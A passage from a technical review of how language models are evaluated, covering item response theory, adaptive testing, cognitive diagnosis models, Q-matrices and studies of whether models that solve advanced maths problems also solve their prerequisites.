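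Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *Zipbench* (2026) examined four benchmarks with 20 models each and reports that stronger models solve everything weaker ones solve, apart from noise. Its evidence is that each model's success rate is high on items that are easy for models in general and drops around a threshold. But two models could have the same success rate on items of similar difficulty and still fail different items. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses a single ability as a working assumption while acknowledging that the assumption never holds exactly.

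Luo and colleagues give an extreme counterexample from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. On the Web of Lies task, one model got all 122 items whose answer was "Yes" right and all 128 items whose answer was "No" wrong, while another model did the opposite. No single ordering of the items by difficulty fits both models. The cause is probably a bias towards one answer rather than a difference in reasoning, but a single ability scale can't represent either.

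Filtering may remove such patterns before testing begins. ATLAS discards items whose correlation with models' total scores is below 0.1, as well as items that more than 95% of models get right. If weak models tend to solve an item and strong models tend to fail it, the correlation is negative and ATLAS discards the item. Such items are among the most useful to an evaluator looking for a jagged frontier. Filtering reduced TruthfulQA from 817 questions to 627, although some of the 190 removed were just too easy.

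The filter is useful because it also rejects items with wrong answer keys, on which strong models lose a point for the correct answer. Fluid Benchmarking achieves a similar result without removing items beforehand, since it rarely selects items with low discrimination. Its 100-question MMLU tests contained 0.01 mislabelled items on average, compared with 0.75 under random selection. The correlation alone does not show whether a rejected item is faulty or models really are uneven on it, so someone has to read it.

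### Items that no earlier model solved

Calibration also limits how well a test can measure a new model that is stronger than all the calibration models. If no calibration model solved an item, the data show only that it is very hard. Any sufficiently high difficulty fits the data equally well, so the estimate depends on the statistician's starting assumptions. Hofmann and colleagues note that a fixed calibration effectively gives all such items the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model will quickly reach these items, but their estimated difficulties don't show which are harder. ATLAS removes them because it discards items on which models' answers hardly vary.

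Parameters estimated from weaker models may also be wrong for items that some of those models solved. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), which uses models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, warns that the hardest items and the items that best separate models could be different for larger models. ATLAS provides some evidence on this. Li and colleagues calibrated the ARC science questions on models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. The average error in ability rose from 0.084–0.120 to 0.126–0.162, depending on the stopping limit. The increase is moderate, but most of the later models were probably not much stronger than the best earlier ones.

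Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) reach a harsher conclusion in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. They compared 11 methods of predicting a full benchmark score from a few items, using 19 benchmarks. Taking a random sample and filling in the missing answers by regression beat most of the more elaborate methods. All 11 methods depended on the new model being similar to earlier ones. When it was stronger than the models used to train the prediction methods, few did better than the plain average of a random sample. They developed a correction that consistently beat this average, but only modestly.

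Later work is more optimistic about prediction in general. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts scores on 133 benchmarks and estimates how reliable each prediction is, partly from how much different predictors disagree. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) uses earlier models' responses even if those models answered different questions. These methods could save a lot of money on models that resemble their predecessors. At the frontier, though, predictors based on the same earlier models may all miss a new ability, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they are right. The average score on a random sample of questions is less precise, but it doesn't depend on earlier models.

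### Continuous scores, medicine and safety

Many tasks, such as translation and summarisation, have graded scores. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) extend adaptive testing to these tasks in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*. They treat each score as normally distributed around the value that the logistic formula predicts. Using about 2% of the items, they ranked groups of four models. The average rank correlation with the full results was 0.75, compared with 0.62 for random items and 0.71 for a static subset. The savings exceed the work of calibration only after about 70 models. When they tested three models from families absent from the calibration, the static subset ranked them in roughly reverse order on TruthfulQA, while the adaptive test still ranked them fairly well.

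*Latency-Response Theory Model* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the length of a model's written reasoning as a second source of evidence about its ability, because more able models in the paper's data tended to write longer reasoning.

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built an adaptive medical test from 2,815 exam questions calibrated on more than 40,000 medical students (*Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*). The test gave 38 language models an average of 37 questions each, and its ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full set. They also report that it reproduced the ranking of all 38 models exactly, which is surprising because the standard error was about 0.3 and many models adjacent in the ranking differed by less than 0.05.

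Zheng and colleagues checked that a single ability fits the students' answers, but did not check this for the models' answers. The question bank was also too easy for the strongest models. Its hardest question had a difficulty of 1.44, while these models had abilities above 2. One of them needed 73 questions, about three times as many as some weaker models.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks. On AIR-Bench 2024, the method ranked ten held-out models using six of the 5,694 items, and its rankings had an average correlation of 0.91 with the full ranking. The method was less useful elsewhere: random selection did as well on HarmBench and better on SafetyBench, where it reached a correlation of 0.90 with about 556 items and the adaptive test had not done so with 3,000. Spagliardi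 and colleagues also warn that safety may not be a single trait, since a model can refuse direct requests for harmful help and still be vulnerable to hidden instructions.

### Why one number is not a skill profile

A short test can rank models well and still leave most skills untested. AIR-Bench covers 314 categories of risk, so six items can't show which of them a model handles badly. Choosing items by how much information they give about overall ability can also skew the mix of subjects. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) analysed 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects. The engineering questions were the most useful for distinguishing strong models but made up only 4% of the benchmark, while the mathematics questions contributed little relative to their number. An adaptive test of a strong model might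 therefore include many engineering questions and hardly any mathematics questions, unless the evaluator sets a quota for each subject.

Even a perfect ability estimate doesn't show which items an AI model can solve. Suppose two AI models answer the same 20 items, all with equal discrimination. Under the two-parameter model, their ability estimates depend only on how many items each gets right. An AI model that solves the ten easiest items and fails the ten hardest therefore gets the same estimate as one that does the reverse.

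An evaluator could still use the ability estimate to predict the success rate on each skill, and count a skill as mastered if the prediction exceeds a threshold. But every predicted rate rises with ability, so the possible profiles form a chain in which each contains all the skills in the one before. With 100 skills, there are at most 101 possible profiles. In the five-skill mathematics example, the prerequisites allow a model to master either fractions or linear equations without the other, but this method could produce at most one of these two profiles.

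A single ability score can hide large differences between models. In Luo and colleagues' data, a small Phi-3 model and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model differed by only 14 right answers out of 5,761, but exactly one of them was right on 2,158 items. Noise could explain some of these disagreements, but the differences between tasks are too large to be noise. The Phi model scored 92% on adjective order and 22% on geometric shapes, while the DeepSeek model scored 56% on both. A scale that gives every item equal discrimination would assign the two models almost the same ability, and therefore predict almost the same score for both on each task.

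## Estimating skill mastery from benchmark answers

Cognitive diagnosis models replace the single ability estimate with a yes-or-no value for each skill. With *K* skills, a test taker's profile is a list α = (α₁, …, α_K), where α_k is 1 if the test taker has mastered skill *k* and 0 otherwise. The Q-matrix has a row for each item and a column for each skill, and the entry q_jk is 1 if item *j* requires skill *k* and 0 otherwise. The evaluator uses the Q-matrix to infer which profile most likely produced the test taker's answers.

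### Items that need every skill and items that need only one

The DINA model (short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate") assumes that a test taker needs every skill listed for an item. For test taker *i* and item *j*, the quantity

η_ij = ∏_k α_ik^{q_jk}

is 1 if the test taker has all the required skills and 0 if any is missing. The probability of a right answer is then

P(right) = (1 − s_j)^{η_ij} × g_j^{1 − η_ij},

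where s_j is the item's slip rate and g_j its lucky-guess rate. In the DINO model, which has an "or" gate, any one of the listed skills is enough, so η_ij is 1 if the test taker has at least one of them.

Take fractions and linear equations, neither of which requires the other in the five-skill example. Item 1 asks for 1/2 + 1/3, item 2 asks for the solution of 2*x* + 3 = 11, and item 3 asks for the solution of *x*/2 + *x*/3 = 5. Their rows in the Q-matrix are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). With a slip rate of 10% and a guess rate of 20%, the chances of a right answer are:

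| Profile | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 (DINA) | Item 3 (DINO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither skill | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Fractions only | 90% | 20% | 20% | 90% |
| Linear equations only | 20% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Both skills | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Suppose an AI model gets items 1 and 2 right and item 3 wrong. If the four profiles were equally likely beforehand, DINA puts the probability that the AI model has both skills at 67% after the first two answers and 20% after all three. The AI model may have both skills but be unable to combine them. DINA can't represent this unless the evaluator adds the combination as a third skill.

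Real items can fall between the two formulas. Arda and colleagues describe a puzzle about people trading books, which requires tracking both events and objects. AI models with both skills solved it 74% of the time, those with one solved it 33% or 22% of the time, depending on which skill they had, and those with neither solved it 10% of the time. DINA would give the last three groups the same success rate. Another item combines a word limit with dialogue in Urdu. The success rate was 97% with only the word-limit skill and 42% with only the Urdu skill, so the skills are hardly interchangeable, although Arda and colleagues say that either is enough. A more general model, GDINA, gives each combination of required skills its own success rate, but this requires estimating more quantities.

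### From a Q-matrix to a knowledge structure

Without slips and guesses, each profile determines the set of items a test taker can solve, and these sets form a knowledge structure on the items. In the example, DINA generates the states ∅, {1}, {2} and {1, 2, 3}. The set {1, 2} is missing because a test taker with both skills can also solve item 3. DINA structures are always closed under intersection but not always under union, as this example shows. DINO structures are always closed under union, so they are knowledge spaces.

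Heller, Stefanutti and colleagues (2015), in *On the Link between Cognitive Diagnostic Models and Knowledge Space Theory*, prove that a version of DINA is equivalent to an extension of the basic local independence model (BLIM) that adds underlying skills. In this version of DINA, an item can have several alternative sets of required skills, much like the clauses of a surmise system. The BLIM itself specifies which sets of items people can solve and leaves open which skills explain them. *The BLIM, the DINA, and Their Polytomous Extensions* calls it a marginal model for whole classes of diagnosis models, so some psychologists are wrong to claim that it is just DINA with one skill per item.

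### Testing a hierarchy

A Q-matrix does not specify which skills are prerequisites for others, so the evaluator adds an attribute hierarchy. The hierarchy sets the population share to zero for every profile that includes a skill without its prerequisites. In the five-skill example, this eliminates 24 of the 32 profiles.

In *Hypothesis Testing for Hierarchical Structures in Cognitive Diagnosis Models*, Ma and Xu (2021) explain how to test such a hierarchy against data. The analyst fits the diagnosis model twice, once with the forbidden shares fixed at zero and once with all shares free. The free version always fits at least as well, so the analyst has to decide whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. The usual chi-squared test is unreliable because a share of zero is at the edge of its possible range. Ma and Xu recommend generating many artificial data sets from the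 fitted hierarchy, fitting both versions to each, and counting how often the improvement is as large as in the real data. If it rarely is, the analyst rejects the hierarchy.

Some Q-matrices make this test impossible. Suppose an evaluator lists addition as a requirement of every multiplication item, because long multiplication involves adding. Under DINA, a model that can multiply but not add then lacks a required skill on every item. It should answer like a model that can do neither, so no amount of data can reveal the prerequisite violation. The evaluator needs some items that list only multiplication.

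The test also doesn't measure how often models violate a prerequisite. It may reject a prerequisite that holds for 99% of models when the sample includes thousands of them, and may fail to reject one that several models violate when the sample has only 20.

Arda and colleagues looked for asymmetries in their estimated profiles instead of testing a hierarchy. Of the 55 models that had mastered the combinatorics of dice rolls, 52 had also mastered divisibility rules for factorials, but only 52 of the 167 models that had mastered the divisibility rules had mastered dice rolls. They found 304 such links among 100 skills. In the median link, 87% of the models with the rarer skill also had the more common one, so inferring the common skill would be wrong for about one model in eight. They counted a skill as mastered if a model's predicted success rate on it exceeded 50%. When they also tried 40%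 and 60%, only 29 links appeared at all three thresholds. The links also varied by model family, with an overlap of 9% to 31% between pairs of families. These links are too unstable to serve as prerequisites in an adaptive test.

### Finding the Q-matrix

Experts usually write the Q-matrix, but this is slow for a benchmark with thousands of items. Arda and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini name the skills for 9,523 items and then grouped similar names automatically. Human annotators accepted 83.6% of the assignments in a sample, but some assignments are still odd. For example, the "quadratic formula" group includes a question about the greatest value of (*a* + *b*)/*a* for given ranges of *a* and *b*, which doesn't require the formula.

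The annotators judged whether each listed skill was necessary, but not whether any skills were missing. Under DINA, if the matrix omits a necessary skill, models that lack it will seem to slip. If the matrix lists an unnecessary skill, models that lack it will seem to make lucky guesses.

Agreement with experts is not enough to validate a Q-matrix. Zhang, Jin and Xue (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction*, had four language models write matrices for 11 fraction problems. Matrices that overlapped with the experts' version to a similar degree differed in how well they fitted the answers of 536 people. An analyst can try to estimate the matrix from the answers alone, but Liu, Xu and Ying (2010), in *Theory of self-learning Q-matrix*, warn that the answers often do not determine it.

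### Diagnosing 2,765 models

Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, combine the text of the items with the answers. They used the hardest level of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and started with 4,491 models and 1,324 items from a public leaderboard. They removed models and items with less than 5% correct, which left 2,765 models and 903 items. Their method then had four steps:

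1. Convert each problem and its solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group similar items. This produced 28 groups of at least ten items each.
2. Treat each group as a skill. Gemini 3 Pro summarised what the items in a group required, and the researchers checked the summaries against frequent keywords.
3. Build a starting Q-matrix in which every item requires only the skill of its own group.
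4. Fit DINA to the answers, estimating the profiles, the slip and guess rates, and a revised Q-matrix together. Each entry of the starting matrix had a 90% prior probability of being right, so the answers could overrule it.

With 28 skills there are about 268 million possible profiles. The algorithm avoids listing them by updating one mastery value at a time. It was tested in simulations with 30 skills, 1,000 items, 3,000 test takers and slip and guess rates of 30%. It recovered 98% of the individual mastery values, but got the whole profile right for only 61% of test takers. The simulated test takers followed DINA exactly, so these results are evidence that the algorithm works but don't show whether language models fit DINA.

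Some of the revisions to the Q-matrix make sense. One problem asks for the shortest distance from the origin to a parabola, and the algorithm added "solve equations" to its original skill, "range of functions". But the algorithm also marked a problem about adding up the odd integers between 500 and 700 as requiring "game theory with integers". Liu and colleagues call that entry noise, but DINA treats it as a real requirement. An extra skill can improve the fit by picking out a smaller and stronger group of models, even if it has nothing to do with the problem.

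The estimated profiles differ between model families, largely in overall level. Qwen models had average mastery probabilities of roughly 0.55 to 0.75 on nearly all skills, while Gemma, LLaMA, Mistral and several other families were mostly between 0.25 and 0.45. DeepSeek models were more uneven, with 0.58 on common divisors and multiples but 0.20 on vector operations.

Models based on LLaMA 2 had an average accuracy of 28.5%, compared with 12.1% for those based on the newer LLaMA 3. This gap may be due more to which LLaMA 2 derivatives were on the leaderboard and passed the 5% filter than to differences between the two generations.

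### What mastery means in these profiles

On average, models that had supposedly mastered every skill an item required got it right 53% of the time. Models that lacked at least one required skill got it right 15% of the time. The average slip rate was therefore 47%, compared with about 20% in ALEKS. "Mastery" here means belonging to the better of two groups, and a model in that group could easily fall below a threshold of 80% or 90%.

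As with Bayesian knowledge tracing, the profile can still look very certain. At the average rates, three right answers in a row on items that require only one skill raise the probability of mastery from 50% to 98%, but the model could easily fail the next problem.

Liu and colleagues attribute the high slip rate to the difficulty of the benchmark, on which the average accuracy was 26%. They note that items with fewer right answers had higher slip rates, with a correlation of −0.88. But much of this correlation follows from arithmetic. If half of the models count as having the required skills and only 10% of all models solve an item, at most 20% of the models with the skills can have solved it.

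Difficulty is also an incomplete explanation. In DINA, an item can be hard because few models have the skills it requires. If most models with those skills still fail, the item probably requires something that is not in the Q-matrix, such as carrying out a long calculation without an error. The 28 skills are groups of problems with similar texts, which may not match the abilities that determine whether models succeed. The 15% success rate without mastery also suggests a mismatch, because the answers are numbers or expressions rather than multiple-choice options and blind guesses would rarely be right. Some of these successes may come from memorised problems, other solution methods or unnecessary entries in the Q-matrix.

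Easier problems on the same 28 skills could help separate these explanations. If models estimated to have mastered a skill solved nearly all of its easier problems, difficulty would be a good explanation for the slips. If success still varied widely within a skill, and depended more on the length of the solution than on the topic, the skills would be the wrong units to measure.

Liu and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.96 between a model's average mastery and its plain accuracy. This supports the overall level of the profiles, but not the estimates for individual skills. Shuffling those estimates among the skills in each model's profile would change neither the average mastery nor the correlation.

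The study imposed no prerequisites among skills, so all 268 million profiles were possible. It estimated each model's profile from its answers to all 903 items. The study therefore provides no evidence that an evaluator could skip testing some skills and infer them from others.

### Comparison with plain success rates

*From Scores to Skills* (Kuang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) diagnosed 30 models on 70 concepts from the Chinese accountancy exam, using three expert-written questions per concept. Its method, which is not DINA, looks for a small number of hidden skills that reproduce both the models' answers and the experts' Q-matrix, then calculates each model's proficiency on each concept.

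The results are hard to interpret because GLM4 mastered 40 concepts with 63% accuracy, while Gemini 2.5 Pro mastered 33 with 84% accuracy. GLM4's right answers may have been concentrated in fewer concepts, or the difference may come from the method. The method reproduced 94% of the answers, compared with 71% and 75% for two alternatives, but these were the same answers used to fit it. To check the diagnosis, Kuang and colleagues examined two concepts that Claude 3.5 had not mastered and found that it had answered all six questions wrong, which a simple count would also have shown.

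*Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) provides a better check. It estimates 41 models' mathematical abilities from each of three benchmarks separately, as continuous scores rather than yes-or-no values. For the 19 abilities with more than ten items in every benchmark, the median rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.66. This is encouraging, but a model that is good at mathematics in general will tend to score well on every ability in every benchmark. That would produce a positive correlation even if the separate ability scores added little to a single overall score.

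An evaluator can also report accuracy by skill without estimating any hidden variables. In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) extract skills from step-by-step solutions written by a model and group items from 12 benchmarks into "skill slices". Accuracy on a slice is easy to check and requires no assumption about how skills combine. But a low score may come from lacking a different skill. If half the items in a fractions slice also require long division, a model that is perfect at fractions but cannot do long division will score 50% on the slice. A diagnosis model can separate the two skills if the Q-matrix is right and some items require only one of them. It is much less useful when every item requires only one skill.

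Arda and colleagues measured how much their profiles add to simpler scores. For 41 skills, they calculated the correlation between estimated mastery and accuracy on new items, controlling for a model's overall accuracy. The average was 0.35, but it was still 0.22 when they shuffled the new items among the skills within each benchmark. The correlation fell to 0.135 when they controlled for accuracy on each of the five benchmarks, and to 0.021 when they controlled for accuracy on the benchmarks' 38 subtasks, so subtask scores contained nearly all the information in the profiles that helped predict the new results.

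## Whether models that solve advanced problems also solve their prerequisites

An evaluator who skips prerequisite questions assumes that a model that solves an advanced problem can also solve the simpler ones it depends on. Cui and colleagues tested this assumption by giving eight language models 4,118 school mathematics questions and checking the answers against their prerequisite graph. They ran the same check on the records of 18,066 students who had worked on questions from the same collection.

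### The prerequisite satisfaction ratio

Let *K* be the set of questions a test taker got right, and Pre(*q*) the set of questions that are prerequisites of *q*. For each question *q* in *K*, the prerequisite satisfaction ratio is

PSR(*q*, *K*) = |Pre(*q*) ∩ *K*| / |Pre(*q*)|,

which is the share of *q*'s prerequisites that the test taker also got right. If the graph is correct and nobody slips or guesses, the ratio is always 1.

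Suppose the five-skill domain has one question per skill, and a model gets addition, multiplication and quadratic equations right. Multiplication has one prerequisite, addition, so its ratio is 1. Quadratic equations have three prerequisites, and the model failed one of them (linear equations), so the ratio is 2/3. Addition has no prerequisites, so it has no ratio. The average ratio is 83%. If we pool the prerequisites instead, the model got three out of four right, or 75%. It got every prerequisite right for one of the two questions, or 50%.

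The table gives the pooled ratio and the share of right answers for which the test taker also got every prerequisite right.

| Test taker | Accuracy | Prerequisites right | All prerequisites right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 21.7% | 29.9% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 63.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 71.6% | 79.0% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.1% | 82.8% | 27.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0% | 84.9% | 31.1% |
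| Qwen2.5-32B | 84.9% | 86.2% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85.0% | 86.2% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3-80B | 92.5% | 93.9% | 48.2% |
| Students | 79.6% | 93.6% | 72.7% |

When students answered a problem correctly, they also got all of its prerequisites right 72.7% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the best model. Cui and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is "fragmented rather than hierarchical".

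The last column is a harsh measure because failing one prerequisite counts the same as failing all of them. If a question has 16 prerequisites and a model gets each one right 94% of the time, independently, it gets all 16 right only 37% of the time. For adaptive testing, comparing the first two columns is more useful, since it indicates how much an evaluator can learn about the prerequisites from a right answer on an advanced question. For the four most accurate models, that is very little. GPT-4.1-mini got 86.2% of the prerequisites right, against 85.0% of all questions, and the difference for the other three was between 0.9 and 1.4 points. It was 6 to 8 points for the weaker models and 14 for the students.

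An evaluator who assumed that GPT-4.1-mini had solved every prerequisite of the questions it solved would be wrong for 13.8% of those prerequisites. The error rate would be 15% if the evaluator looked at no answers and assumed the model had solved every question.

Accurate models have less room for a gain, but this explains only part of the difference, because their failure rates also fell by a smaller proportion than the students' did. The students failed 20.4% of all questions and 6.4% of the prerequisites of questions they had solved, a reduction of 69%. For the four most accurate models, the reduction was between 6% and 19%.

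Prerequisite questions may also be easier or harder than the collection as a whole. If they are easier, some of the gain would appear even for a test taker whose answers were unrelated to each other. A cleaner test would compare a model's accuracy on the prerequisites of questions it solved with its accuracy on the prerequisites of questions it failed, but Cui and colleagues calculate the ratio only for solved questions.

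Errors in the graph could hide a real dependence. A false link joins two unrelated questions, so a model's success on one does little to predict its success on the other beyond what its general level predicts. If only about half the links are right, the gain on the true links could be roughly double, which would still be only 2 or 3 points for the strongest models. Cui and colleagues repeated the analysis on the questions whose tags they had checked by hand. The four most accurate models' ratios then ranged from 0.1 points below their accuracy to 2.2 points above it. The share with every prerequisite right rose to 55.7% for Qwen3-80B and 81.6% for students, as expected, because these questions had an average of 7.7 prerequisites instead of 16.4.

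### Wrong answers and missing skills

A model can fail a prerequisite question without lacking the skill. Each model answered each question once, so a slip counts as a violation. A model that had mastered every skill in the graph but slipped at random on 15% of questions would have an accuracy and a prerequisite satisfaction ratio both of about 85%, close to the figures for GPT-4.1-mini. With a mastery threshold of 80%, a profile that credited the hypothetical model with every prerequisite would be correct.

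Some of the failures probably have little to do with mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 16% of the questions wrong, which is surprising because they come from a Chinese collection for third-graders. Some are demanding puzzles, such as working out how many rabbits are in a cage from the number of heads and legs. But Cui and colleagues used an English translation in which three quarters of the questions are fill-in-the-blank, so a mistranslation, an unexpected answer format or a wrong answer key could also explain many errors.

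An analyst could separate slips from missing skills by calculating a model's success rate on each concept and looking for concepts above the mastery threshold whose prerequisites fall below it. The data should allow this for many concepts, since there are 4,118 questions and at most 480 concepts. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that single answers are an imperfect proxy for mastery and suggest estimating mastery by concept in future work. Until someone does this, their results are good evidence that one right answer does not predict other individual answers well, but weaker evidence that models lack prerequisite skills.

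The results also provide little evidence about the leading models of late 2026, none of which were tested. A model with 99% accuracy and random errors would get all 16 prerequisites of a question right 85% of the time, more often than the students did. Testing the strongest models for violations therefore requires questions hard enough that they get a fair number wrong.

### Why the students are hard to compare

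The student records come from *XES3G5M* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a data set compiled from classwork and homework. It has about 5.5 million answers to 7,652 questions, or about 307 answers per student, so a typical student attempted at most 4% of the questions. The 14-point gain depends on how Cui and colleagues counted prerequisites that a student never attempted, which they do not explain.

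If the paper counted only attempted prerequisites, many ratios should be based on one or two questions. A student who failed the only prerequisite they attempted would have a ratio of 0, yet fewer than 0.01% of the student ratios are below 20%. If the paper counted unattempted prerequisites as wrong, the ratios would be far lower than 93.6%. It may have counted them as right, or pooled the answers of many students into one knowledge state. Pooling would be misleading, because a "student" who solves every question that most students solve would probably have an accuracy well above 79.6%, and much of the gain could disappear. The reported shares of student ratios in different ranges also add up to 100.7%, which is more than rounding can explain.

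The students and Qwen3-80B got almost the same share of prerequisites right, but the students got all of them right much more often. This difference could also come from counting fewer prerequisites for students. With independent errors and a success rate of about 94%, a test taker would get every prerequisite right 72% of the time if there were 5 and 49% of the time if there were 11. Alternatively, students' failures may cluster on fewer questions.

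Able students contribute more right answers and also do better on prerequisites, which raises the ratio even if the skills are unrelated. The spread of accuracy among the students suggests that this explains only about 2 of the 14 points. Nearly all the students' records cover more than a year, which lowers the ratio, because a child who fails a multiplication question in autumn, learns multiplication, and solves a harder question in spring will appear to violate a prerequisite.

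There is better evidence that the inference works for students. In the ALEKS assessments, students correctly answered about 80% of check questions on problem types that the system listed as mastered, most of which it had not tested, and about 10% on types it listed as not mastered. The models' figures do not depend on the comparison with students, because every model answered every question.

### Whether stronger models know everything weaker ones know

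Models might have a consistent order of their own that differs from the human curriculum. In that case, a stronger model should solve nearly everything a weaker one solves. Cui and colleagues measure this with the knowledge overlap coefficient,

KOC(*K*₁, *K*₂) = |*K*₁ ∩ *K*₂| / min(|*K*₁|, |*K*₂|),

which is the share of the weaker model's solved questions that the stronger model also solves. It requires no prerequisite graph. Since a strong model will solve most questions anyway, they correct for chance:

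KOC_norm = (KOC − *p*) / (1 − *p*),

where *p* is the stronger model's accuracy. Suppose that, out of ten questions, one model solves eight, another solves six, and they have five in common. The raw coefficient is 5/6, or 0.83, but the stronger model would be expected to solve 80% of any set of questions. The corrected value is only 0.17.

Three groups of students, divided by ability, overlapped almost perfectly. The open models overlapped less, but still fairly strongly. The two closed models, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a corrected overlap of only 0.38. Models overlapped less with students than the student groups did with each other, and this overlap seemed to fall as the models became stronger.

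Given the two models' accuracies, a corrected overlap of 0.38 means that GPT-4.1-mini solved about 91% of the questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved, only about six percentage points more than the 85% expected by chance. One model succeeded and the other failed on about 17% of all questions. Both failed about 7%, three times as many as expected by chance, so the models share some difficulties or the collection contains some faulty questions.

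The comparison with students is biased against the models. Each student group contained thousands of people, and Cui and colleagues treated a question as known to a group if more than half of the group's answers to it were right, which averages out individual slips. Each model answered each question only once, so its slips were not averaged out.

This difference alone could produce results like those reported. Suppose a third of the questions are easy, a third medium and a third hard. Students in a weak group solve 80%, 40% and 20% of them, and students in a strong group solve 95%, 60% and 30%. After averaging, the weak group counts as knowing the easy questions and the strong group as knowing the easy and medium ones, so the corrected overlap is a perfect 1. But if individual answers are independent within each level of difficulty, the overlap between one weak student and one strong student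 would be only about 0.37. A fair test would compare individual students with single runs of models, or student groups with averages over many runs. The overlap result is not good evidence that models are less orderly than students.

### Prerequisites as examples in the prompt

Cui and colleagues also tried putting three solved examples in the prompt before each of 1,417 questions. They expected examples of a question's prerequisites to help more than other examples if models organise mathematics by prerequisites. Prerequisite examples lowered accuracy by 0.56 points for Qwen2.5-7B, and raised it by 0.70 points for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.50 points for Qwen3-80B. Examples that used the same skill or had similar wording generally helped more, and for Qwen2.5-32B random examples did as well as prerequisite examples.

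A change of half a point is about seven questions, which could be chance. Even a clear result would reveal little about the models' knowledge states. Knowledge space theory does not predict that a worked linear equation will help someone who can already solve linear equations. A similar problem can help more just by demonstrating a method that the model can reuse.

### Solving the parts but not the whole

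Composite problems avoid much of the dispute over which skills are prerequisites, because each problem contains its parts. A model that solves the whole problem but fails a part has violated a prerequisite. Failing the whole after solving every part is not a violation, since prerequisites are necessary for an advanced skill but need not be sufficient. Researchers have mostly studied this second case, which they call a compositionality gap. It matters to evaluators who want to infer success on a combined task from success on its parts, as the DINA model does.

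*AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests models on problems that combine an everyday judgement with one step of arithmetic. A typical problem lists the tools in a garage and asks how many belong in a cabinet for electrical equipment, so the model has to decide which tools are electrical and add up their numbers. Across 61 models, the median accuracy was above 85% on each step alone. The models solved both steps separately in nearly 75% of cases but solved only 42% of the combined problems at the median. This gap was small or absent on two older benchmarks whose problems combine steps of the same type.

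Human volunteers solved 82.8% of the combined problems and both parts of 78.9%, so they showed no gap. The higher score on the combined problems does not show that anyone solved a problem without being able to solve its parts, since different people answered the whole and the parts.

The gap appears to shrink when models reason before answering. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) tested models on two-step questions, such as finding the birth year of a book's author from the book's title. On questions where a model could answer both steps, GPT-4o failed the combination 49% of the time, while the reasoning model o4-mini failed 18%. DeepSeek-V3 failed 41%, and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, failed 31%. These models are old as of late 2026, so current models may have gaps of different sizes.

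Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, had GPT-5.4 divide 354 mathematics problems into intermediate steps with known answers. They gave six models eight attempts at each problem, first without help, then with a list of the steps, and finally with the steps and their answers. They also tested each step separately. For 33% to 48% of the problems, depending on the model, the model could solve every step separately but never solved the whole problem, even when given the steps and their answers.

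Faulty grading explains some of this. After the researchers removed cases that another language model had flagged as grading or format errors, the range was 24% to 37%. They also gave a different version of Qwen3-8B 18 problems where they had judged the failure to combine steps to be genuine, along with all the step answers. It solved 16 of them at least once, and 5 of the 18 turned out to have defective reference answers. In at least one clear failure, the model solved both steps in all eight separate attempts but failed the whole problem eight times even when given both answers, while gpt-oss-20b solved it six times with the same help.

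### Solving the whole but not the parts

The counts that Wang and colleagues report can also be used to look for prerequisite violations. The table shows how often each model could solve every step of a problem, separately for problems it had and had not solved in full without help. The researchers produced the two trained versions of Qwen3-8B themselves.

| Model | Problems solved | All steps solved, if it solved the whole | All steps solved, if it failed the whole |
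|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 161 | 87.6% | 85.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 143 | 75.5% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, rewarded for final answers | 106 | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, also rewarded for steps | 96 | 91.7% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 76 | 92.1% | 84.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52 | 73.1% | 76.2% |

Most of the models were about as likely to solve all of a problem's steps whether or not they had solved the whole problem, and two of them were slightly less likely to do so if they had solved it. DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 143 problems but failed at least one step in 35 of them. An evaluator who assumed it could do every step of the problems it solved would have been wrong for about a quarter of them.

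Random slips are an unlikely explanation here. Wang and colleagues counted a step as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded, and a model that succeeds half the time would fail all eight only 0.4% of the time. But a step with a wrong reference answer would look unsolved however often a model tried it. Their grading program was also strict. GPT-5.5 accepted 12.7% of 997 sampled responses that the program had rejected. A model may also have solved the whole problem by a method that did not use the step it failed.

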